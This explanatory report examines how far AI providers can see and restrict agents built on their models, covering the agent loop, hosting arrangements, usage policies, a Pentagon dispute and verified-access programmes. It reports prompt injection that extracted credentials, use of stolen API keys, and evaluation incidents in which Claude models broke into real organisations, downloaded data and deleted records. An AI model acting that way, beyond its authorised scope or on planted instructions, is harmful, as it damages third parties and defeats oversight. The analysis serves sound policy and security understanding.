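# Can an AI provider restrict what agents built on its models do?

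## What a provider can see and control when an agent acts

An AI provider, such as Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) or OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), runs an AI model on its own computers and sells access to it. Many customers use these models to build agents. In an agent, the model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model reads the result and chooses again. Agents write and run programs, operate web browsers, send messages and move money. Providers publish rules on what customers may do with their models, but much of what an agent does happens on machines that the provider neither owns nor sees. How well a provider can restrict an agent to permitted tasks depends on which parts of the agent's work pass through the provider's systems.

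Security testing shows the difficulty. Suppose an online shop hires a small security firm to find flaws in its web servers. The firm runs an agent on a provider's model, and the agent probes the servers, tries to break in wherever it finds a likely weakness, and writes a report. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service of this kind, AWS Security Agent, which AWS says attempts to exploit suspected flaws to confirm that they are real. Such work is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. A criminal's agent would send much the same traffic to the same servers, but without the shop's permission.

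Up to five parties are involved in the test. The provider runs the model. A cloud company may resell access to it. The deployer, here the security firm, builds or runs the agent. The user, for instance a shop employee who orders a test through the firm's website, gives the agent its task. The agent's actions may also affect a third party that agreed to nothing, such as the payment company whose systems connect to the shop's. The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* argues that the company that trains a model, the company that hosts it, the developer who builds software around it and the person who types the request all steer what the agent does to that third party, so none of them is plainly in charge. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to developers, cloud customers and end users, and makes them responsible for the actions of agents they build or deploy.

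### One pass through the loop

The security firm writes or installs a harness, the software that passes information to the model and executes what the model requests. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers, sets out the exchange between harness and model. In the shop's case one pass runs like this:

1. The harness sends the provider an input. It contains the task ("test the web servers at these addresses") and a list of the tools on offer, with the form of input that each one takes. All of it reaches the provider.
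2. The provider's computers run the model on that input and produce an output. The provider can check both, and can refuse to answer.
3. If the model has chosen an action, the output contains a tool call. Its parts, according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, are an identifier, the name of a tool and the input for that tool, such as the address of a page to examine. Once the provider has sent the call to the harness, it cannot take the call back.
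4. The harness executes the call on the firm's machine, and traffic goes from there to the shop's server. None of this passes through the provider.
5. The harness sends a new request with the earlier messages, the model's reply and the result of the tool call. Only now does the provider receive the result, in whatever form the harness gives it. The loop returns to the second step and goes on until the model produces a final answer or a refusal, or stops for some other reason.

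The model only emits requests, and the customer's code carries them out. According to Anthropic's guide, the model receives only the customer's description of a tool and the result the customer returns, not the code in between. A provider can see that the firm's agent called a tool to examine a login page, but it has no direct way to check whether the tool did what the customer described.

The provider learns an action's effect only when the harness sends its next request, and it never learns the effect of the last tool call if the firm then shuts the loop down. But the harness must send the provider a request for every new decision, so a test that takes several hundred steps gives the provider several hundred chances to stop it. This is the main reason a provider has any control over an agent on someone else's machine.

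Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and one form of code execution on its own servers, so it can watch those tools' actions as they happen. A single customer request can set off several such actions before an answer comes back. But the tools a security tester needs most, such as a command line or a browser, run on the customer's side, and according to Anthropic's guide, tools that customers define account for the "vast majority" of tool traffic.

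### What the provider can do, and what it cannot know

A provider can control only its own service. Under Anthropic's policy, the company may warn a customer or "throttle, limit, suspend, or terminate" access, and automatic safeguards may block particular outputs. Within the loop, the provider can refuse at the second step, slow the rate at which passes begin, or close the account so that no further pass begins. It cannot control the fourth step. If the agent has already deleted a customer database from the shop's server, closing the firm's account prevents further deletions but does not restore the database or erase data the agent has already copied.

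The provider also can't tell from an agent's instructions whether the work is authorized. Anthropic forbids its customers to look for or exploit flaws in a system without the owner's authorization, but allows the same work with it. A tool call's legitimacy therefore depends on an agreement between the shop and the firm, and the provider is not a party to it. The firm can write in its instructions that the shop has agreed, whether or not it has.

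An exception is when the seller of the agent requires proof. AWS's *Enable penetration test* says that customers of AWS Security Agent must verify ownership of every target domain before a test can start. They do this by adding a record to the domain's entry in the internet's address system or by placing a unique token on the web server, which ordinarily only somebody who controls the domain or server can do. (Private networks have a separate method.) This is much better evidence than a sentence in a prompt, but it shows control over a domain name, not necessarily over every machine the name leads to. Verifying a domain by either method also covers all its subdomains, and a shop may well have pointed one of those at a machine that its payment company runs.

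### Four ways to host an agent

The description so far applies when the firm runs the harness and buys access directly from the provider. Three other arrangements are common, and the provider can see much more or much less depending on which one is used.

| Arrangement | Who runs the model | Who executes the tool calls | Who can keep records of the model's inputs and outputs | Who can cut the agent off |
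|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider hosts the agent | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider or deployer, even in the middle of a task |
| The deployer hosts the agent | Provider | Mostly the deployer | Provider and deployer | Provider, at the next request; deployer, at any time |
| The deployer buys access through a cloud company that runs the model | Cloud company | Mostly the deployer | Cloud company and deployer | Cloud company, at the next request; deployer, at any time |
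| The deployer runs an open-weight model on its own machines | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

A provider sees most when it hosts the whole agent. Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* describes a service in which Anthropic supplies the harness, a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) for running tools, and a full history of events. The customer can redirect or interrupt the agent while it works. Because the tool calls run on Anthropic's machines, Anthropic also has access to the fourth step of the loop, where it could stop an action after the model requests it but before it runs. Anthropic still doesn't control the shop's server, so it can't undo what the agent has already done there.

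Customers can reduce what the provider sees and controls by running part or all of the agent service themselves. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes self-hosted sandboxes, where the agent loop stays on Anthropic's infrastructure while the tools run on the customer's. This suits companies that do not want their files to leave their own systems. Another variant runs the entire service on the customer's infrastructure. A deployer can therefore use the provider's agent service and still execute every action where the provider cannot see it.

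When the deployer hosts the agent, the provider sees each request as it arrives but does not necessarily keep it. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic does not retain the content of API requests by default, except for its most capable models, for which it requires 30 days of retention. It may also keep content that its automated systems have flagged.

When customers get a model through a cloud company, the provider may have no part in running or monitoring it. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for renting models, AWS runs the Claude models, sets the limits on volume and processes the data. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* contrasts this with a second product, which customers also buy through AWS but which Anthropic operates and monitors itself. A security firm that says it gets Claude "through Amazon" could be using either product.

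The division of labour between AWS and Anthropic on Bedrock has also changed within months. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that customers who wanted that model had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, where staff could review them. Data for earlier models had stayed with AWS. AWS has since dropped the sharing. Under the current terms in AWS's *Data retention*, AWS keeps the content for up to 30 days and its own staff carry out the human review that Anthropic requires. Under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may also question customers about their use and suspend those who break the terms or do not reply. Anthropic can still set conditions, and its *Covered Models* extends the retention rule for its strongest models to every platform that offers them, but on Bedrock it relies on AWS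 to review the content.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its original developer cannot refuse them service or cut them off. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways of governing models while they run and found that fifteen already rely on technology in commercial use. This finding covers models served by large commercial providers, and Ansari treats local running as a limit on it. Even for commercial services, it holds only if the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. Retraining a model removes its built-in restrictions, but controls on the platform around it can survive. A security firm that runs an open-weight model on rented cloud machines may therefore still be subject to the cloud company's controls, whereas no AI supplier could restrict the firm if it used its own hardware.

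### Four ways an agent leaves its approved task

Even with a good view of the loop, a provider faces different problems depending on why the agent is doing something it should not.

The customer may lie, as when a firm claims that the shop hired it but the shop has never heard of it. False pretences can work without a single suspicious message, as a case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows. An app studio used Claude to play the members of more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the money-making. Anthropic says it retains data because some misuse surfaces only when its systems can compare many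 requests. In security work, one customer can also be both honest and dishonest towards the same target. An attacker in Anthropic's threat report claimed to have collected bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had also broken into and extorted.

Sometimes somebody else is using an honest customer's account. Thieves steal API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's software to a provider, and the provider then sees a legitimate company's name on a criminal's requests. One group in the same report used a stolen key to run attacks for roughly three weeks, and a lone political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Reseller networks, unauthorised services that pass their customers' requests to a provider through many accounts, also hide who is using a model. Anthropic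 found that the Chinese AI company Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Those customers believed they were using Moonshot's model. Checking the original account holder's identity does little against key theft or resale, because someone else is giving the instructions.

Outsiders can also redirect an agent without access to the account. Agents read web pages, files and messages, and an attacker can plant instructions in that material, hoping the model will follow them. This is called prompt injection. The shop's tester would be exposed whenever it read a page that a stranger could edit. In one case from Anthropic's report, a criminal planted instructions that caused an AI vendor's automated testing system to hand over its credentials, including working keys for several AI providers. The same actor then used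 similar techniques to attack about thirty AI companies in around four days. The provider has an advantage against these attacks because the planted text has to pass through its model to have any effect, but it still has to distinguish the planted instructions from the content the agent was supposed to read.

Finally, the agent may stray even when nobody deceives it. The best evidence comes from security tests much like the shop's. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during exercises, and a fourth incident came to light in August. According to Anthropic's later analysis, the models had been told to retrieve a secret from a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and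 their instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with a similar name to the target's, recognised that it was real, assumed that it was part of the exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run with added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This is a reason for the shop to name the permitted servers explicitly, though a clear instruction would only reduce the risk.

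Anthropic had every transcript of these runs, a better view than a provider normally has of a customer's agent, yet it did not notice the fourth incident, from January, for about seven months. However, it had deliberately switched off its usual cyber safeguards for the tests, and it later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The internet connection in these runs was open by mistake, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had given Claude Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, again with the safeguards off, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

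### The mechanisms

Providers and deployers have a sequence of tools against these failures:

- A usage policy tells customers which tasks the provider permits and gives it grounds to act when they break the rules.
- Verified access opens a sensitive field, such as security testing, only to customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked.
- Limits on tools and destinations, including allowlists that permit named sites and refuse everything else, narrow what an agent can reach whatever its reasons for trying.
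- Rate limits cap the requests or tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) that one account can use in a given time.
- Call logs record the account, time, input and output of each request, so that the provider can look for patterns that no single exchange reveals.
- Suspension and termination stop an offender's next request, for as long as the offender cannot get in through another account.
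- Tests of the whole arrangement look for the gaps between these controls before an attacker or a straying agent finds them.
- Contracts and liability law settle who answers to the shop, or to its payment company, for damage that the controls did not prevent.

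## Writing the rules and getting customers to accept them

Every other control refers back to the usage policy. A provider needs a rule the security firm has broken in order to suspend it, and a filter needs a definition of what to block. The policy also tells the firm before it starts that it may not probe a stranger's servers, and helps determine who should have kept the agent within the rules. (Liability law determines what an injured third party can do with the policy.) But the policy can't block anything by itself. A harness will execute a tool call even if the policy forbids it. Anthropic's June 2024 policy already banned passing off a model's output as a human's and hiding misuse behind multiple accounts, but neither rule prevented the dating-app deception or Moonshot's resale of Claude.

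Customers can accept the rules just by using the service. Under Google's *Abuse monitoring*, a page for developers who build on its Gemini models, sending requests to the models counts as agreement. Anthropic emails customers when it changes its policy. The policy also applies to the shop employee who orders a test through the firm's website, but that employee has probably never read it. Anthropic relies on the firm, which could lose its account, to make its users follow the rules.

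Providers have sometimes required more than acceptance of their rules. The change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows that OpenAI once reviewed developers' applications before launch. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register and instead monitored for violations. The version of the policies that took effect on 20 November 2026 again requires approval in advance for national security, intelligence and law enforcement work, and for services that give third parties direct access to OpenAI's models.

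### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's current policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. It sets prohibitions for everyone, extra requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for particular products such as chatbots and agents.

The universal prohibitions fall under fifteen headings, from weapons and critical infrastructure to spam and sexually explicit content. Some protect the controls themselves by barring customers from opening another account to get around a ban, reselling access without permission, or trying to persuade the model to ignore its restrictions. Anthropic's automatic filters do not match its rules exactly. Anthropic notes that a customer who runs into a block has not necessarily broken the policy. Much of what the policy forbids, such as concealing who paid for a message, would also be hard for any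 filter to recognise.

The second layer covers advice and decisions about individuals in eleven areas, including law, medicine, credit, housing and employment. If a landlord uses an AI agent to rank rental applications, a qualified person with the authority to change the ranking must "meaningfully review" it before the landlord acts on it. The reviewer remains responsible for the result, and the landlord must tell applicants that AI played a part. Review is unnecessary for a few listed decisions that go entirely in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. Partial approvals still need review, as does approving a tenant, which is not on the list.

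Anthropic has changed the scope of these requirements more than once. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), the company said that they applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to dealings between businesses. The current text has no such limit and names the screening of job candidates, which one business's software often does for another. It exempts cases where the model only applies a fixed formula without judging the individual, but the customer will often decide whether its own agent qualifies. Anthropic also can't see the review, so it can't distinguish a manager who reads each recommendation from one who clicks "approve" without reading.

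The rules for physical actions are more concrete. They apply when hardware acts on a model's output without a person approving it and could injure someone: vehicles and drones in shared spaces, heavy machinery, dangerous chemicals or currents, medical devices, safety systems and industrial plant. If a warehouse has a Claude-based agent steer a robot arm near its packers, the policy requires:

- a qualified person who can watch the arm and stop it at any time;
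- an arm that stops, or holds a safe state, when that person intervenes or when the connection to Anthropic's service drops;
- limits on speed, force, reach and the like that the arm or a separate controller enforces independently of the model's output.

Household devices that stay within their manufacturer's safety limits are exempt if they can cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience. Commands that a qualified person reviews before the equipment runs them are also exempt.

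The independent limit is probably the part of the policy best suited to an agent that works out of the provider's sight. A speed limiter works the same way whether the model has made a mistake, the customer has lied or an outsider has planted an instruction. The requirement about lost connections also makes it safer to suspend a customer's account, which could otherwise leave the arm moving in the middle of a job with nothing controlling it. But Anthropic cannot directly check that the limiter exists.

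The clause that makes users responsible for their agents is short and makes no exception for an agent that strays on its own or follows a planted instruction. Read literally, it requires the security firm to prevent all the failures described earlier, including some that Anthropic failed to prevent in its own tests. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* adds examples, including flooding a crisis helpline, manipulating online polls, filing abuse reports in bulk and getting into someone's account with their stored credentials. Most of these were offences before agents existed, but an agent lets one person commit them on a larger scale.

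### How OpenAI and Google treat the same points

OpenAI has a single list of prohibitions with no separate clause on agents, but one rule is broad enough to cover them. It forbids automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review, and actions include decisions, transactions, submissions and "other steps". The rule would apply to an agent that files an immigration form or moves a client's savings. Anthropic's rule for the same areas deals mainly with recommendations, and it exempts an agent that carries out a decision a person has already made.

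Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older, and much of it forbids "generating or distributing content" of various kinds. Such wording suits a chatbot better than an agent, which can delete a database without producing any objectionable text. In that case, Google would have to rely on its more general bans on illegal activity and on disrupting other people's services.

| Point | Anthropic (November 2026) | OpenAI (November 2026) | Google (December 2024) |
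|---|---|---|---|
| Security testing | Allowed with the system owner's authorisation | Bans breaching "another's system or property" and malicious or abusive cyber activity | Bans facilitating malware, phishing or harm to others' infrastructure; does not mention the owner's consent |
| Decisions about people | Qualified reviewer, and disclosure to the person affected | Human review of high-stakes actions | Human supervision of automated decisions that harm individual rights |
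| Machinery | Person able to stop it, and limits independent of the model | No separate rules; human review covers infrastructure and product safety components | No separate rules |
| Agents | Users answer for their agents' actions | No separate clause | No separate clause |
| Exceptions | Contracts tailored to certain government customers | Case-by-case approval of named partners and uses | Possible where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms, or for educational, scientific or artistic reasons |

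### Banning an activity, or banning it without permission

A provider can forbid an activity outright or forbid it unless someone with the right to allow it has agreed. This choice comes up throughout these policies, including in the first row of the table.

In the shop's case, an outright ban on exploiting security flaws would be easier to enforce, because the provider would only have to recognise an attack in the agent's tool calls, without checking anyone's intentions or paperwork. But the provider would lose the security firm as a customer, and the shop would learn of its flaws only when a criminal exploited them. Anthropic therefore makes an exception for work that the system's owner has authorised, which also covers the customer's own systems and work within a company's bug bounty programme or disclosure policy. The exception protects the honest firm, but Anthropic can't tell from the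 traffic alone whether it applies. Google's text doesn't mention consent, so the same firm would have to argue that its tests cause no "harm" or "abuse", or hope to qualify for one of Google's general exceptions.

An outright ban on political uses blocks legitimate work, but a provider might keep one because it is easier to apply than a rule against deception. Anthropic used to prohibit all campaigning and lobbying. It dropped the blanket ban in 2025 after users complained that it obstructed policy research, civic education and political writing, and it now targets deception and disruption. Under its *Political campaigning restrictions*, OpenAI prohibits campaigns from using its models to create individualised voter messages for distribution, even if a person reviews each one, or to build an agent that talks to voters. OpenAI's rule blocks many honest campaigns that Anthropic's would allow,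 but Anthropic has to work out whether a message is deceptive, which often depends on facts outside the message.

A third form of the rule requires permission from the provider itself, which avoids part of the problem. OpenAI forbids intelligence and law enforcement uses "without our review and approval", and it knows whether it has approved a customer. Programmes that verify security testers work in a similar way. Both depend on how well the provider checks customers beforehand and whether it can hold them to the conditions after approval. Enforcing the conditions is hardest when the customer is a government.

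### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic's public policy forbids developing weapons and using Claude for battlefield management, which would rule out much military work. But the policy also allows Anthropic to agree different terms with certain government customers. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had such terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025. The policy for those models permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

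In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to allow any lawful use in all its AI contracts. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, the department would designate the company a supply chain risk to national security, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

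Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. He also argued that a promise to stay within the law would not rule out mass surveillance, because AI makes it possible to use information about Americans in ways that legislators never had in mind. He offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

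The department's central argument was about who decides how the military uses Claude. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had proposed at one meeting that officials call the company in real time to request exceptions to its red lines. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, though Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable or alter the model during fighting. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs the department, argued more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders uncertain whether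 a tool they depend on will be available. That is a reasonable concern for any customer whose work can't wait for a supplier's approval.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the department had relied on two supply chain laws. The courts reached opposite results.

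The district court in California first blocked the measures in late March and then, on 27 August, ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law that Congress wrote to address sabotage. Lin accepted that the department could buy its AI from whomever it liked. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the order permanently blocks the challenged measures without requiring the military to keep using Claude.

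The undisputed facts in that case show that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the restrictions on the department "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the department's prompts. Claude Gov had a monitoring tool that gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the tool could not intervene. Anthropic also could not alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. If the department had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic could have learned of it only from someone else. The same facts weaken Michael's warning, and the government backed away from its claim that Anthropic had a back door.

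On 25 September, in the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the department. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. The majority also held that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's political views. It noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

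The two courts' descriptions of Claude are easier to reconcile than their rulings. Anthropic can't switch off a model running on a military network, but a tendency to refuse certain tasks is part of the model wherever it runs. In the one incident that the California ruling examines, the refusals came from the commercial version of Claude, which a public health agency was using instead of the government version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A provider that wants its rules to hold on a customer's own network has to train them into the model. A trained restriction worries a military customer more than a contract clause does, because no official can waive it in an emergency.

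The exclusion currently stands under one law but not the other. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

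Whatever the outcome, the dispute shows that a provider can risk large losses by holding to its usage policy. Anthropic told the appeals court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in cancelled contracts. Few providers could take that risk over two clauses they could not enforce.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language OpenAI published allows "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected, and then adds limits.

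The published clause on weapons is narrower than the red line, because it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to these laws and policies as they stand today, so loosening them later would not change what the department may do. But the published excerpt gives a date for only one department policy, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

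OpenAI and the department strengthened the text on surveillance within days. On 2 March they amended it to say that the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, and extended the ban to personal data that the government buys commercially. The department also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. This partly answers Amodei's point about gaps in the law. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" do not rule out accidental surveillance, and one of Anthropic's fears was that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

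OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. The department gets access only through the cloud, OpenAI runs and updates its own filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances stay involved. If this works as described, OpenAI can refuse a request before the model's answer reaches the harness, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, so a cloud service could not power them. This argument assumes that no weapon will take its instructions over a network connection.

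Outsiders have no way to confirm any of this. The Intercept (2026) reported OpenAI's assurances but warned readers not to expect proof. OpenAI's position has since become more qualified. In July, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) announced a set of principles that also cover the existing agreement, and described the original restrictions as consistent with them. Under the principles, OpenAI does not rule out work on targeting but gives it closer scrutiny, and it objects to weapons that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization". It also accepts that it may have a limited view of what the customer is doing in highly sensitive settings. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government breaks it, as any supplier could, but it would first have to find out about the breach.

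### What Microsoft could not see for itself

A provider may learn from the press how a customer is using its products, as Microsoft did with the Israeli military. In August 2025 Harry Davies of the *Guardian* and Yuval Abraham of *+972 Magazine* reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. In May, after looking into the military's use of its products, Microsoft had said that it had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers.

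After the report, Microsoft opened a second review, and on 25 September 2025 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Smith said that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s account. The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, and did not open the customer's files because Microsoft's privacy commitments forbade it. The records showed, among other things, how much storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had provided information Microsoft could not obtain itself.

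The data sat on Microsoft's own machines, so the obstacle was the company's promise to its customers, not a technical limit. AI providers make similar promises to business customers, for good reasons, so enforcing a rule against surveillance depends on an employee, a journalist or an unusual bill revealing the violation. Once Microsoft had evidence, it did enforce its rule against a military customer, and it did not lose in court for doing so. But the *Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, well before the cut-off, and that intelligence sources expected them to go to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but may have done little to stop it.

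### Licences for open-weight models

The provider of an open-weight model has no service to withdraw. Once someone has downloaded the files, the provider can restrict what they do with the model only through its licence, which permits use on certain conditions.

Some licences for downloadable models include a usage policy much like those for hosted models, with terms meant to keep it in force when the model is shared or modified. Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), which covers a family of medical models, also applies to models derived from them and forbids users to allow anyone else to break the rules. The licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, requires anyone who passes the model on to pass on its use restrictions too. It also reserves a right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", although the licensor cannot remotely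 restrict a copy running on a disconnected computer.

Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models prohibited military uses and espionage. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army, had adapted a Llama model into a tool for military intelligence work. Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and against its policy, but it could do little more. Llama's licence allows Meta to end a violator's rights and requires the violator to delete the model, but Meta would have to find the copy and then persuade a court with power over the user to enforce the deletion. Within days of the report, Meta announced an exception to its ban on military uses, making Llama available to US defence agencies and their contractors.

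A licence can still influence people who have something to lose. A security firm with a reputation and paying clients has reason to avoid building its business on a breach of contract, and a cloud company may refuse to host a model for someone who is violating the model's licence. Neither does much to deter a criminal gang or a foreign army. Many developers have stopped trying to restrict use this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard software licence that doesn't restrict what the model is used for. A security firm that runs R1 on its own computers is not bound by a usage policy, so only the law and its agreement with the shop determine which servers it may attack.

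## Opening sensitive task domains only to verified customers

An authorised security test looks the same as an attack, so a filter that checks only the request either blocks security firms or helps criminals. Providers have therefore started to loosen their filters for customers whose identity and purpose they have verified, while keeping them strict for the general public.

Anthropic came to a similar view in biology after studying how researchers had used its models. In two cases from its September 2026 threat report, scientists in state-backed programmes used Claude to design or redesign toxins, largely with medical aims. Claude's biology filter let most of the work through, as intended, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons. But research on new painkillers can also yield new paralysing agents, and a filter can't reliably identify which one a scientist wants. Anthropic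 concluded that trusted user programmes are the "only safe way" to offer its most advanced biological capabilities.

### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

Daybreak is OpenAI's set of security products. Its access programme gives approved customers what OpenAI calls reduced refusals, meaning that the model turns down fewer security requests. A customer goes through five steps:

1. Application. Individuals apply on a web page and companies apply inside the product, where an administrator has to submit the form. OpenAI may ask about the organisation, its security skills, the defensive work it plans and the account it will use. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.
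2. Identity check. Individuals must prove who they are and that they are at least 18. Companies may go through a separate review. OpenAI's support staff can't overrule a failed check or explain it.
3. Account security. Individuals must register a hardware key, a small physical device that they use to sign in. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count. The rule took effect on 1 September 2026, and existing users had until 1 October to comply. Anyone who later drops below one qualifying key can lose approval and have to verify again.
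4. Tier. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds authorised attacks on systems and controlled research into new flaws, and only businesses can get it.
5. Switches. Approval changes nothing until an owner of the organisation turns Daybreak on for particular staff or a particular project. On newer models, the user or the firm's software must also select it for each request.

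The switches let the security firm loosen the filters for its testing agent but keep them on for its sales chatbot, so an outsider who hijacks the chatbot gets only the standard model.

Hardware keys suit agents less well, as Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* describes. An agent may make hundreds of requests with nobody at the keyboard, so it could not run if every request needed a key. If only the sign-in needs one, a thief who takes over the session afterwards does not need the key. For GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that requires separate approval, OpenAI also requires the customer's requests to come from a network address on an allowlist, a control that works for unattended software.

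With Daybreak Red, the firm may test the shop's servers if the shop has explicitly authorised the testing. But OpenAI bars customers from building Daybreak into anything their own customers use, so the firm could not connect Daybreak to the website where shop employees order tests. OpenAI directs businesses that want to do this to a separate partner programme.

### The staged release of GPT-6 Astra

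In April 2026, OpenAI began offering a special model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to vetted "critical cyber defenders" (Çelebi, 2026), shortly after Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for public release. GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August. GPT-6 Astra was a harder case because OpenAI wanted to sell it to everyone.

Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model gets that rating if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests in which the model built one chain of exploits that ran commands on a computer once its browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system.

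OpenAI announced on 1 September that it would release Astra separately from its advanced cyber capabilities, which a small group of "alpha testers" would get first. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that the testers were people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, including the US government, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. The general release began two days later. Selected Daybreak organisations received Astra first, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reported that this short wait annoyed users and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised.

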